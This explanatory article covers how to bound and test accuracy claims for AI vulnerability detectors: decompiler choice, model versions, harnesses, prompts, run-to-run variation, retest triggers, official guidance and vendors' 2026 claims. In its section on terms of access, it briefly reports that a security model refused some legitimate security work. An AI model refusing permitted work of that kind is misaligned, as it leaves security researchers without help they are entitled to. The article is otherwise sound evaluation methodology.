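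Different measures can also favour different decompilers. The *VulDec* decompiler's output was much closer to the original code than that of a larger rival that starts from Ghidra's output (32.8% similarity against 13.6%). But only 34.3% of VulDec's results ran correctly, compared with 59.8% of the rival's. An analyst who wants readable code could reasonably choose VulDec, while an engineer who wants to rebuild a lost program could choose the rival.

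### What success on five tools supports

Suppose a developer tests a detector with five decompilers and it works with all of them, where "works" means meeting a standard set in advance, such as 80% accuracy. Let p be the share of all decompilers with which it would work. If the developer chose the five at random, the chance of five successes is p⁵. Setting p⁵ = 0.05 gives

p = 0.05^(1/5) = 0.55

If the detector worked with fewer than 55% of tools, it would succeed in all five trials less than 5% of the time. The 95% lower bound is therefore 55%, so the detector could still fail with four tools in ten.

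| Tools tested, all successfully | 95% lower bound on the share that work |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 22% |
| 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 20 | 86% |
| 59 | 95% |

With four successes out of five, the bound falls to 34%. Testing more functions with the same five tools makes the result for each tool more precise but does not raise the bound, just as testing more functions from the same projects does not replace testing new projects.

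Researchers seldom choose tools at random. The malware study used Ghidra and RetDec, out of four popular decompilers, because both are free and open source, and Fan and colleagues chose IDA Pro because they consider it the most accurate. The output of popular tools may be easier for a model because it is more common in training data. If so, the true share could be below the calculated bound.

For decompilers, testing every one in use is often better than sampling. If a company's analysts use only the four popular ones, the developer can test all four without inferring anything about the rest. Compilers come in far more combinations of version, setting and processor, so sampling makes more sense for them. A developer could draw 59 of Shi and colleagues' 320 configurations at random. If the detector worked with all 59, it would very probably work with at least 95% of the 320. But the test would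 give no evidence about compilers other than the two Shi and colleagues used.

Detectors that judge whether a person or a language model wrote a piece of code face a harder version of this problem. For them, the relevant tool is the model that generated the code. A detector may learn one generator's habits, such as how it names variables or where it puts comments, and these can change with the next release. Testing a detector on new code from the generators it was trained on does not show whether it works on others. The developer has to leave all code from at least one generator out of training and test on that. Even if the detector succeeded on five randomly chosen generators, the result would apply only to generators available at the time, because next year's models could not have been picked.

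### Common formats and training on many tools

A claim can extend to a new tool without new labels if the tool's output can be converted into the same input the model already receives. Suppose a converter renames variables in order of appearance and writes every loop in a standard way. In the packet-length example, it could turn the two `-O2` versions into identical text, and a deterministic model would then give the same answer for both.

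The developer can measure the share of test functions, q, for which the converted output of both tools is identical. The model's answers can differ only on the rest, so its accuracy with the two tools can differ by at most 1 − q. If accuracy is 90% with IDA Pro and q is 0.8, accuracy with Ghidra on the same functions is at least 70%. If q is 0.99, it is at least 89%. Measuring q requires no new labels, only a second run of the tools on the same programs.

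A converter that puts code into a common format must keep the information the model needs, such as the buffer sizes that VulDeePecker's placeholders can hide. A common format can also make the model depend on the tool that produces it. Ghidra translates programs for different processors into its own internal language, P-code, which may help a model handle several processors. But IDA Pro and RetDec use other internal languages, so a model that takes P-code as input still needs Ghidra.

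The other option is to train on several tools, and *Decaf* recommends a wide range of compiler configurations. If a model is trained and tested on output from Ghidra and IDA Pro, its score supports a claim about those two decompilers, but does not show that it has learned to ignore differences between decompilers in general. Risse and Böhme's experiments with harmless edits give some reason for caution, since training on a mixture of edits recovered only part of the performance lost on a new one.

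The developer can check this by leaving out one tool at a time. With four decompilers, the developer trains on three, tests on the fourth, and repeats until each has been left out once. Success on all four would be much better evidence about a fifth decompiler than four scores on familiar tools. The formula gives a lower bound of 47%, but this is only a rough guide because the four training sets overlap and the tools were not chosen at random.

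## Results tied to one model version

A detector's results can change even if the code, compiler and decompiler stay the same, because the supplier may update the model or somebody may edit its prompt. A model version is one exact configuration of a model and the software that runs it, and changing any of the parts below can alter the answers.

| Part | Example of a change | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|
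| Weights | The supplier releases a new snapshot | Any answer can change |
| Fine-tuning | The owner trains the model on new examples | Gains on those examples, losses on others |
| Numerical precision | The supplier rounds the weights from 16 bits to 4 to save memory | Close decisions go the other way |
| Tokeniser | The model splits code into different tokens | The same function takes up more of the input limit |
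| System prompt | The standing instructions define "vulnerability" more narrowly | Fewer reports |
| Decoding settings | The model picks its words with more randomness | Two runs on one function disagree |
| Context limit | The model accepts shorter inputs | The flawed line falls outside the input |
| Agent software | The agent loses its search tool | It cannot find a function's callers |
| Compute budget | The agent gets 10 steps instead of 75 | It stops before reaching the flaw |

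A product name doesn't specify most of these parts. Microsoft once updated the weights of Phi-3 Mini without changing the name, though it published scores for both versions. A model can also have two names, as GLM-5.3-Flash did when its developer offered it for free testing as "Ox Alpha".

Scores can also depend on the terms of access. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, tested Anthropic's Mythos Preview through a restricted programme, without the extra safeguards in Anthropic's generally available models. The model still refused some legitimate security work. A refusal counts as a missed flaw, so a model with the usual safeguards may score lower than one tested through the restricted programme.

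### Papers that do not identify their model

Evertz and colleagues reviewed 72 security papers and found that 53 (73.6%) did not identify their model precisely enough for others to reproduce the results. Another 9 had the same problem in part, and none of the 62 discussed it. They also found that 34 papers (47.2%) extended findings from some models to others without testing them. Of these, 14 did so throughout, 19 did so in part, and one probably did.

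To measure how much the model version can affect results, the team repeated a published experiment on detecting hateful tweets. The original paper named its model only as "GPT-4", so they tried three models from that family. The counts in the last two columns assume a test set of 416 tweets, 156 of them hateful, which is consistent with the percentages.

| Version | Precision | Recall | Hateful tweets found | Other tweets flagged |
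|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4-0613 | 87% | 82% | 128 | 19 |
| gpt-4-0125-preview | 96% | 41% | 64 | 3 |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | 88% | 62% | 96 | 13 |

The sampling margin on each recall is 6 to 8 points, far too small to explain the differences. The two later models seem to have applied a stricter definition of hate. For example, gpt-4.1 judged one insult toxic but not hateful because the insult did not incite violence. Evertz and colleagues acknowledge that a different prompt might have removed much of the gap. A vulnerability detector could change in the same way if a new version stopped counting crashes that nobody can exploit. But the experiment used old models and a non-security task, so it shows only that a change of version can matter this much.

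Evertz and colleagues also tested how reliably three open-weight models, which anyone can download, kept to their instructions at different levels of numerical precision. Copies rounded to 2 or 3 bits usually did worse than 8-bit copies. At 4 bits, one supplier's copy of CodeLlama failed nearly four times as often as another supplier's, so a model's name and precision may not be enough to identify a version.

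### Newer versions that found less

In a more recent security study, *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026) ran 24 combinations of model and agent software, twice each, on a production codebase that forwards requests to language models. The codebase's flaws were not public, so the models are unlikely to have memorised them. Each model searched about 150 files and then reviewed its own reports. A different model checked the new findings that survived this review, and a working demonstration had to confirm them.

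Two of the 24 combinations differed only in the version of DeepSeek V4 Pro.

| | Version 0423 | Version 0813 |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed flaws, first run | 59 | 49 |
| Confirmed flaws, second run | 79 | 51 |
| Share of reports rejected or unresolved | 26.3% | 5.5% |
| Rejected or unresolved reports per run (calculated) | about 25 | about 3 |

The later version found 19 fewer flaws per run on average, but it produced about 22 fewer bad reports. Strict self-review may be part of the reason, since version 0813 rejected nearly a quarter of the real flaws it had found. A team might prefer the later version if it has few reviewers, or the earlier one if missing a flaw would be serious. The size of the drop in flaws found is uncertain because each version had only two runs, and the earlier version's runs differed by 20 flaws.

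Tal, Kloos and colleagues (2026), in *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*, ran several Claude models five times on each of ten small JavaScript applications. They scored the models' reports against those of Snyk's own commercial static analyser, so the scores measure agreement with that product rather than accuracy, as they acknowledge. Claude Opus 4.6 at medium reasoning effort had an F1 of 75.4%. Opus 4.7 at maximum effort had an F1 of 68.8% and cost more than five times as much. Its recall was slightly higher (71.4% against 68.0%), but its precision was much lower (69.6% against 91.5%).

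Some of the extra reports may be correct. In one application, every run of every model reported a database flaw that Snyk's analyser had missed, and the team thinks it is probably real. The comparison also changed both the model version and the effort setting, so it cannot separate their effects. Raising the effort on Opus 4.6 from medium to high doubled the cost but left F1 at about 75%.

### Agent software, prompts and budgets

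Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of SWE-bench Pro with a standard scaffold and 55.4% with Claude Code, according to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026). The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) lists scores for the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet that range from 33.6% to 53.6% across scaffolds. The scores it lists for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 range only from 73.2% to 77.6%. The lowest of these belongs to Opus 4, so the effect of the scaffold alone may be even smaller.

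Two other benchmarks also found that the scaffold had modest effects on recent models' scores. *SWE-Serve* (2026) tests agents on software that serves language models to users. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 each attempted 53 tasks three times. With a generic scaffold, both succeeded in 75.5% of attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 73.6% with OpenAI's Codex, and Opus 5 in 69.8% with Claude Code. These are differences of 3 and 9 attempts out of 159, too few to show that the generic scaffold is better. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) ran three open-weight models in three scaffolds on 642 tasks and found that the scaffold mainly affected how many tokens the models used. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one scaffold and 2.6 million in another.

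Prompts had a larger effect on some models in Galea Curmi and Wilde's tests. The table shows the average number of confirmed flaws with a short prompt, a detailed one, and the detailed prompt plus a map of which functions call which.

| Model | Short prompt | Detailed prompt | Detailed prompt and map |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.0 | 86.5 | 80.0 |
| Composer-2.5 | 72.5 | 91.5 | 87.0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 30.5 | 71.5 | 42.0 |
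| Gemma-4-31B | 13.0 | 21.0 | 25.5 |

The detailed prompt more than doubled the number of flaws that GLM-5.1 found, though the share of its reports that failed the checks also rose, from 13% to 28%. Only Gemma found more flaws with the map than with the detailed prompt alone. The other gains came from the prompt, and the map seems to have cancelled part of them. The paper's main comparison, between the first and last columns, suggests that the map helps weaker models because it includes the gains from the prompt. The averages are rough, since GLM-5.1 with the map found 29 flaws in one run and 55 in the other.

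A low step limit can make a good agent scaffold look harmful. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026) tested SWE-agent-LM-32B, a model fine-tuned to work in a particular scaffold, on writing missing methods in a Python project. The model scored 66.6 without the scaffold, 39.6 with it and a 10-step limit, and 63.5 with it and a 75-step limit. An evaluator who tried only the 10-step limit would have blamed the scaffold for the whole 27-point loss, when about 24 points of it came from the limit.

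The computing environment can also affect scores. *Position* (2026), a paper on coding benchmarks, cites a study by the company AI21 of more than 200,000 SWE-bench runs. Even with the same model and scaffold, the pass rate changed materially with the resources each test received and with the random seed.

### One shared flaw in 121

In November 2026 the security vendor Echo reported that three leading models found almost entirely different flaws in the same code (Mitchell, 2026, *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws*). Echo ran Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3 on three open-source projects, using the same agent software and checks. It reduced their 446 findings to 121 candidate flaws by removing repeats, false alarms and documented behaviour. Of these, one was found by all three models, 20 by two models and 100 by only one.

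Echo has a commercial interest in this subject, and Mitchell mentions no repeated runs of the same model. Repeated runs are needed as a baseline because one model can give different results when it searches the same code twice. *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026) ran each of its models three times, and none gave consistent results. In Tal and colleagues' tests, half of the reports that did not match the analyser's appeared in only one of five identical runs.

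Wu, Eykholt and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind *BenchChecker*, measured this variation in *The History Is the Detector*. Their scanner turns past security fixes into search rules, lists the places in a program where a rule might apply, and asks a model to judge each one. They ran it ten times with gpt-5-mini on an old version of Pillow, a Python image library. Each run judged the same 8,115 candidates and reported between 125 and 147 flaws. Together the runs reported 243 different flaws, but only 56 appeared in all ten.

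Based on the averages for the Pillow runs, three runs would report about 184 flaws between them, with about 88 (48%) appearing in all three. For Echo's three models, the overlap was less than 1%. Overlap was more likely in the Pillow runs because the model chose from a fixed list of candidates each time.

Galea Curmi and Wilde's tests are a closer match, since their models searched whole files. The comparison uses the average share of one run's flaws that another run also found:

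- Echo's models made 143 finds in all (1 × 3 + 20 × 2 + 100), or about 48 each. An average pair of models had between 7 and 8 in common, or 16%.
- In Galea Curmi and Wilde's tests, two runs of the same model had between 52% and 90% in common, depending on the model.

Even the lowest of these figures is three times Echo's, so the choice of model probably mattered. But the two studies used different code and different rules for deciding when two reports describe the same flaw. Measuring how much of the disagreement is random would require repeating Echo's runs on its own three projects.

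Changing the model made much less difference in some of Wu, Eykholt and colleagues' tests. On average, a gpt-5-mini run included 79% of the findings from another gpt-5-mini run, and 72 to 78% of those from GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna. However, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reported only 8 flaws from the same candidates, while gpt-5-mini averaged 134. These reports were unconfirmed, so Sonnet may have avoided false alarms as well as missing real flaws. The scanner's results with gpt-5-mini would have been a poor guide to its results with Sonnet.

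Repeated runs can also be evidence that two models differ. Vidoc Security's *we reproduced anthropics mythos findings with public models* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 reproduced a known flaw in the OpenBSD operating system in all three runs, while GPT-5.4 failed in all three. If the models were equally capable, there would be a 1 in 20 chance that all three successes belonged to Opus. This suggests a difference, but Vidoc tried several flaws, and this one separated the models most clearly.

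### Two versions on the same 1,000 functions

Suppose an update raises the number of functions that the 90% detector labels correctly from 900 to 920, on the same 1,000 functions.

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 860 | 40 |
| Old version wrong | 60 | 40 |

Accuracy rises by 2 points, but the update changes 100 verdicts, of which 60 are newly right and 40 newly wrong. McNemar's test uses only these 100. If the two versions were equally accurate, about half of the changes should go each way. The test statistic is

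(60 − 40)² / (60 + 40) = 4.0

Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 about 5% of the time, so the gain just passes the usual standard for significance, but an exact calculation gives a probability of 5.7%, which just misses it. The evidence for an improvement is borderline. The 95% interval for the gain runs from about 0 to 4 points.

The 40 new errors may matter more to a user than the net gain. If the company relied on the old version to catch a particular kind of flaw, and most of the 40 errors involve that kind, the new version is worse for the company despite its higher score.

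McNemar's test also assumes that verdicts change independently, but in the Pillow runs the model judged candidates in small batches, and its verdicts within a batch tended to change together. If the 100 changes were 50 pairs that always changed together, the statistic would be 2.0, well short of the standard.

Some of the 100 changes may be random. The developer can check by running the old version twice. If the two runs differ on 80 functions, the update probably didn't cause most of the changes. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) recommends repeated runs for this reason. Princeton's researchers ran each task five times and found that, across 14 models released between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily while reliability, which includes giving the same result each time, improved only slightly. A more accurate new version may therefore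 be no more consistent than the old one.

### When an old result still applies

An old result carries over if the change cannot affect the output, as when a supplier renames a model but keeps its weights and settings. If the developer can't confirm that nothing else changed, it is enough to run both versions, with randomness turned off, on 300 randomly chosen functions from the code in question. If all 300 verdicts match, the two versions probably disagree on no more than 1% of such functions, at 95% confidence.

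A change in numerical precision or supplier calls for a larger comparison, but most of it needs no labels. As with two decompilers, accuracy can change by no more than the share of verdicts that differ. If a 4-bit copy of the detector gives a different verdict on 5 functions out of 1,000, its accuracy is within half a percentage point of the original's. Recall could still change by as much as 50 percentage points if only 10 of the 1,000 functions are vulnerable, because all 5 changed verdicts could be on those 10.

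A person should therefore check the changed verdicts. This takes little work, because only functions on which the two versions disagree affect the difference in accuracy. In the McNemar example, labelling the 100 functions whose verdicts changed would be enough to calculate the 2-point gain.

A model with new weights or fine-tuning needs a full paired test, with repeated runs if its output varies. The developer should add functions newer than its training data, because the model may have been trained on the old test set. If the agent software, prompt or budget changes, the developer should repeat whole tasks, because the agent may take a different route through the code. The old test items can be reused for this if the weights are the same.

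The number of items the retest needs depends on how large a loss in accuracy the user can accept, which the user should decide beforehand. Suppose that, out of 1,000 verdicts, an update corrects 50 and makes 50 others wrong. The measured accuracy is unchanged, with a margin of error of about 2 percentage points either way. That is precise enough for a user who can accept a loss of 3 points. A user who can accept a loss of only 1 point would need about 3,800 items at the same rate of change.

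## How to write and test a bounded claim

A retest gives the developer a result for one version of the detector on one set of functions. A bounded claim reports that result with the conditions that produced it. The claim "Detects vulnerabilities with 90% accuracy" leaves out these conditions, so a reader has to guess whether the figure applies to next year's code or another decompiler's output.

Many published scores omit basic settings that someone would need to repeat the test. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) examined about 100,000 reported results for 5,816 models and found at least one such setting missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric. Where several organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than 5% in about half of the cases. Different settings may explain much of that difference, but readers cannot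 check this unless the settings are published.

### The parts of the claim

| Part | What to state | What a reader cannot judge without it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Weights, numerical precision, prompt, threshold, agent software and budget | Whether the tested model is the one on sale |
| Task and labels | What the model judges, and what counts as vulnerable | Whether a harmless function that calls a flawed one counts as a flaw |
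| Data | Languages, projects, weakness types, dates, and how the builders chose them | Whether the test code resembles the reader's own |
| Toolchain | Names and versions of compilers, decompilers, analysers and graders | Whether the reader's tools will give the model familiar input |
| Base rate | The share of test items that are vulnerable | How many alarms will be false on the reader's code |
| Metric | Counts, percentage and 95% interval, and the population that the interval covers | Whether chance could explain a rival's lower score |
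| Conditions not tested | Likely uses for which there is no evidence | Which uses need a trial first |

Take the detector that labelled 900 of 1,000 held-out functions correctly. Assume that half of the functions were vulnerable, that its recall was 95% and its false-positive rate 15%, and that the functions came from the same 50 projects as the training data. With some invented details, its developer could write:

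> Detector 1.2 (weights of 3 March 2026, 16-bit precision, threshold 0.5) classified 90% of 1,000 C functions correctly (95% interval: 88.1% to 91.9%). It flagged 475 of 500 vulnerable functions and 75 of 500 benign ones. The functions are a random sample, kept out of training, from the 50 open-source projects that supplied the training data. They date from 2018 to 2024, and the flaws are memory errors of seven types. A function counts as vulnerable if it is the only one that a security patch changed. Parser 2.1 extracted each function from its source file. There are no results for other projects, later code, other languages, decompiled code, or code in which flaws are rare.

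A product page has no room for the full text, but it can link to it from a shorter version: "The model was 90% accurate on C functions, half of them vulnerable, from the 50 projects used in training. We have not yet tested it on other projects."

A buyer can use the counts to work out figures that the developer did not measure. If the error rates stayed the same on code where 1% of functions are vulnerable, about 6% of alarms would be correct. A buyer who saw only "90% accuracy" might have expected nine correct alarms in ten.

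The interval applies only to other functions from the same 50 projects. Even the wider clustered interval would not support a claim about new projects, because the detector was trained on all 50.

The list of untested conditions can never be complete, but it should include those under which a reasonable buyer would otherwise assume the model works. Most buyers of a C vulnerability detector will assume it works on their own projects, but few will assume it works on Cobol.

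### Evidence for a wider claim

Each way of widening the claim needs its own test.

| Wider claim | Least evidence that supports it | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| It works on new projects | A test on whole projects kept out of training, with an interval that treats each project as a cluster | Projects unlike the sample, such as firmware if all the test projects were web servers |
| It works on later code | Training and tuning only on code and labels that existed before a cutoff date, then a test on flaws disclosed afterwards | Anything further ahead than the test period |
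| It works with another tool | A test on the same programs processed with that tool, with new labels if the tool changes the right answers | Every tool not tested |
| A new version is as good | Both versions on the same items, with the acceptable loss fixed beforehand | Whether the new version trained on those items |
| It works in live use | A frozen model on new code from the user's own repositories, where people check random samples of both flagged and unflagged functions | Other users' code, and attackers who adapt |

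The detector may pass two of these tests separately but fail a test that combines them. For example, it might work on an unfamiliar project that uses familiar libraries, and on later code from a familiar project whose coding style has not changed, yet fail when both the project and the libraries are new. A company's live code usually differs from the training data in several ways at once, so the test in the last row uses that code directly instead of combining the earlier results.

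### The test procedure

The developer should first write down the claim, the metric and the lowest acceptable score. The tests then go in this order, with each vulnerable function and its patched version always on the same side of a split:

1. Remove duplicates from the whole dataset, including lightly edited copies. Projects often copy each other's libraries, so holding out one project achieves little if another contains the same files.
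2. Choose whole projects at random and set them aside.
3. From the remaining projects, set aside every flaw disclosed after a cutoff date. Remove any training labels that nobody could have known by then.
4. Group the remaining fixes by weakness type and by the wording of the edit, and set some of these groups aside as unseen fix patterns.
5. Draw an ordinary random test set from what is left. Without it there is no in-distribution score to compare with the others.
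6. Train the model and choose its prompt, threshold and checkpoint on the rest of the data.
7. Freeze the model version and run it once on each test set.
8. Run the frozen model on code that programmers write after the freeze.
9. Publish the results with a list of changes that will trigger a retest.

Ievtushenko and colleagues set aside projects, dates and fix patterns in the same order. This order helps separate the possible causes of a drop in score. The later flaws all come from projects the model has trained on, so a low score on them cannot be due to unfamiliar projects. If the developer set aside the latest flaws first, that group would mix familiar and unfamiliar projects.

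The groups can still differ in difficulty. A developer who can train a second model can check this by splitting the functions from each held-out project into two halves. One model trains without those projects, while the other trains on the first half of their functions and correspondingly less other data. The developer then tests both models on the second half. Because the test items are identical, any consistent difference between the scores comes from familiarity with the projects.

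For step 6, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice*, published in July 2026, recommends three separate sets of items for evaluating language models. Evaluators examine two to five items closely to see how the model behaves, use 70 to 80% to adjust prompts and settings, and keep the other 20 to 30% for the final score. With 1,000 functions, the final test would have 200 to 300, and a measured accuracy of 90% would have a margin of error of 3.4 to 4.2 points. *Best Practice* calls the percentages a rule of thumb and adds that the absolute size of the tuning set usually matters more. A developer who only has to choose between a few prompts could tune on 200 functions and test on 800, which would reduce the margin to 2.1 points.

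"Once" in step 7 allows repeated runs of a model whose answers vary, if the developer set the number of runs beforehand. It also allows the developer to repair a broken grader and rescore the same answers, if they publish both scores. But a developer who changes the model after seeing its score needs new test items.

### Sampling live code

Step 8 is the hardest, because flaws are rare in live code. Suppose a company writes 10,000 functions after the freeze, 100 of them vulnerable, and the detector keeps its recall of 95% and its false-positive rate of 15%. The detector raises 1,580 alarms, of which 95 are correct. If reviewers check 200 alarms at random, they can estimate the detector's precision, which is 6%, to within about 3 percentage points.

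Recall depends on how many flaws the detector missed, and only 5 of the 8,420 unflagged functions contain one. If the reviewers check 300 of these functions and find nothing, about 80 flaws could still remain at 95% confidence. Even if the company takes the 95 correct alarms as known, it could then be confident only that recall is above roughly one half. To raise that lower bound to 90%, the reviewers would have to check about 2,000 unflagged functions and find no flaws. About three times in four, a sample of that size would include at least one of the five missed flaws, so the detector would fail the check even though its true recall is 95%.

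An easier way to estimate recall is to take flaws found in other ways, such as through penetration tests and bug reports, and count how many the detector had already flagged. Those flaws are probably easier to find than average, so the estimate may be too high. Many claims about live use will therefore have to cover only precision and state that recall has not been measured well.

### What should trigger a retest

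The obvious triggers are new weights, further fine-tuning, a new prompt or threshold, another version of a tool, and a new language or kind of project. A change in agent software is also a trigger. Constantin (2026), in *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking*, describes a test by the consulting firm Booz Allen in which only Claude Mythos finished breaking into a live network. A cheap harness then closed the gap between the models. Booz Allen writes in *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) that the unit of risk is increasingly the whole system, meaning the model with its harness, tools and degree of autonomy.

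A claim also needs an expiry date suited to its task, because code and malware change even if the model doesn't. DREBIN's F1 on Android malware dropped sharply in the second year after training, so a claim about a malware classifier that nobody retrains should expire within months. A yearly retest may be enough for claims about finding flaws in a familiar project such as Linux, where an extra year made little difference to the recall of most models.

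### What official guidance asks for

Most official guidance concerns general-purpose language models, and some of it is still in draft. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the first public draft of NIST AI 800-2 in January 2026. The draft covers choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. The guidance on analysis and reporting is the most relevant to qualifying a claim. The comment period closed on 31 March, and NIST does not appear to have finalised the draft since; the International Network's document still linked to it in July. The practices are voluntary.

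The International Network's members are the European Union and nine countries, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan. In its document, the Network asks evaluators to define precisely and in advance what they are measuring, partly because the definition "bounds the scope of the claims" that the results can support. Evaluators should also state which aspects they left out, report the uncertainty in their results, and record the model version, the provider, the evaluation code and all settings.

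The International Network's guidance on external validity is that a test should reflect real use as far as is practical. For a vulnerability detector, that would mean a realistic base rate and the tools the user has. The document does not specify how to divide projects, dates or fix patterns between the sets of items. The network asks evaluators only to explain how they allocated the items, so a purely random split with an explanation would be enough. The document also excludes the interpretation of results and refers readers elsewhere for tests of agents. Following it will help a developer keep good records, but it offers little help with deciding what to write on the product page.

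The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice goes further. According to the International Network, an appendix to its safety and security chapter requires model evaluations to demonstrate external validity, as well as internal validity (that the result is sound under the test's own conditions) and reproducibility. The chapter applies to developers of the most capable general-purpose models who choose to sign the Code. It could cover a security model built on a leading language model, but not a small malware classifier, even though the classifier's developer has just as much reason to test on independent data.

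### How 2026 releases word their claims

In its announcement, *GPT‑6 Cyber*, OpenAI calls the security model it released on 5 November 2026 "a major leap in security research". Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) lists results from the announcement, all from OpenAI's own tests. Single-source figures are normal in this field. Reuel and colleagues found that only one party had reported results for 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs in their collection.

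GPT-6 Cyber developed working exploits for 948 Linux vulnerabilities, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol using the same research harness. This comparison is fairly well bounded and supports a claim about exploiting Linux flaws. It does not show how much the security training contributed, because GPT-5.6 Sol is an older general-purpose model, while GPT-6 Cyber is a version of the newer GPT-6 Astra. On ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can exploit a specified vulnerability, GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5% and its specialised predecessor, GPT-5.6 Cyber, scored 32.1%. GPT-6 Cyber's result is therefore nearly six times or about one and a half times the older model's, depending on the test and the older model chosen. "A major leap" could describe either result, so readers can't tell from that phrase how large the improvement was.

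GPT-6 Cyber also found 81 previously unknown Firefox flaws that Mozilla, the browser's developer, classified as high severity. This is stronger evidence of the model's ability to discover flaws than a benchmark score in one respect, because the model cannot have memorised flaws that nobody had reported. But we cannot calculate precision or recall from the number of flaws found alone.

Claims that a specialised model beats a general one need the same care. SecurityBrief Asia reported that GPT-5.6 Cyber beat GPT-5.6 Sol on one internal test of finding new flaws but did worse on another because its reports were sometimes shorter and less detailed. On a test of exploiting flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, Sol did best with a limit of 300 turns, and the gap was smaller at 600.

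Artificial Analysis (2026) is more specific about what its Cyber Index covers. Version 1 combines three sets of tasks in which models find or fix vulnerabilities with access to the source code. It does not include building exploits. One set has 131 tasks from 131 different C and C++ projects, which avoids the problem of many tasks sharing a project. If those projects were a random sample, a score of 50% on this set would have a margin of error of about 9 points. The company also labels each set with the abilities it tests, so readers can see which abilities are not covered.

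Artificial Analysis describes the index's purpose more broadly, saying it measures how well a model can "support and accelerate" an internal security team. Solving tasks alone is indirect evidence of that. Measuring acceleration would require comparing teams that have the model with teams that don't. The International Network treats this kind of study separately from automated evaluation.

A smaller index has the most closely bounded wording. BB Arena's *Which AI models can find and prove real vulnerabilities?* gives its version (2.0), its update date, the model and the effort setting, and reports that Claude Opus 5 (High) solved 22 of 100 labs. The labs are private practice targets that the models attack without seeing the source code. Two other models solved 21. The margin of error on 22 out of 100 is about 8 points, so a one-lab lead is no basis for preferring Opus 5 on other targets.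 "22 of 100 labs" is still accurate for those labs, but the question in the page's title is much broader.

Other makers describe their tests as more realistic than the evidence supports. Booz Allen presents its Cyber Weapon Index as a measure of what models "can actually execute and create", and the security company GreyNoise invites readers to see which of 46 models are "actually capable of helping defenders". Sanabria (2026), in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, assumes from Booz Allen's description that no defenders or security controls opposed the models. If so, the index shows what a model can do in an undefended network. As Sanabria points out, a good score does not mean a model can hack any company.

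### Whether narrow claims help buyers

A buyer who wants to know whether a detector will work on the company's own code often can't find out from a bounded claim, because nobody has tested the detector there. A wide claim adds no evidence and gives the buyer less reason to look for any. The bounded claim at least identifies what to try in a pilot, and its error rates give the buyer a starting estimate of the number of false alarms.

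A better version of the objection is that ten vendors with ten carefully bounded claims, each about different data, leave the buyer unable to compare the products. A shared index solves this by running every model on the same tasks. In its general notes on indexes for particular professions, Artificial Analysis warns that they "may not apply directly to every use case" but calls them useful for comparing models. The sensible course is to shortlist models with an index, then choose among them by testing them on the company's own code. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), another draft, sets out a four-stage method for designing such an assessment around an organisation's own goals.

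Honest vendors are still at a commercial disadvantage, because "90% accuracy" looks better in an advertisement than a paragraph of conditions. Buyers can reduce this disadvantage by asking every bidder for the same seven parts.

### What the tests cost

The amount of work depends on how much the developer wants to claim. Listing the untested conditions requires no new tests. Removing duplicates and holding out projects, dates and fix patterns takes computing time and perhaps another training run, but few new labels, because the dataset is already labelled. The International Network leaves open what evaluators with small budgets should do first. For vulnerability detectors, holding out projects is a good choice, since most buyers will use the product on projects the developer has never seen.

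Labelling new functions is most of the work, and the same number of labels gives a more precise estimate when they are spread over more projects. Suppose the developer can label 500 functions, accuracy is 90%, and the scores of two functions from the same project have a correlation of 0.2, as in the earlier example. Labelling 20 functions from each of 25 projects gives a margin of error of 5.8 percentage points, while labelling five from each of 100 projects gives 3.5. At ten minutes per function, the limit that Risse and Böhme set for their reviewers, either sample takes up to 83 hours to label, which is a lot for a student project but not for a company that sells security software.

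Holding out data also leaves less for training. The developer can retrain on all the data after the test, but this produces a new, untested version. That version will probably be at least as good, but the developer should state in the claim that the score comes from a model trained on less data.

Outside testers may bear some of the cost of testing a claim. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a voluntary programme that tests models on data their developers have not seen. NIST cautioned against reading too much into the early results because the first phase has few datasets and tasks.

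### Versions that change faster than tests

Booz Allen's index shows how quickly a ranking can become outdated. In its first release, only Claude Mythos got full marks on the network test, and according to Sanabria a second model did so less than a week later. Booz Allen added an addendum with revised rankings and left the original report unchanged. This works well because the first result is still true of the models and software in that test, and readers can see that it is out of date.

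After each update, developers can label only the verdicts that changed instead of repeating every test. In the earlier example, labelling the 100 changed verdicts takes at most 17 hours at ten minutes each. Reusing the same functions across updates brings back adaptive overfitting, so developers should keep replacing some of them with newly labelled live code.

Some products will still change too fast for testing to keep up. If a full test takes two weeks and the supplier releases a version every six weeks, the current version has a test result two thirds of the time. If the supplier releases a version every week, the current version never has a result. A buyer can ask to stay on a tested version for a fixed period, but will miss any improvements released in that time. If the supplier won't agree, the accurate claim is that version 1.2 scored 90% in March and that nobody has tested the version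 now running.
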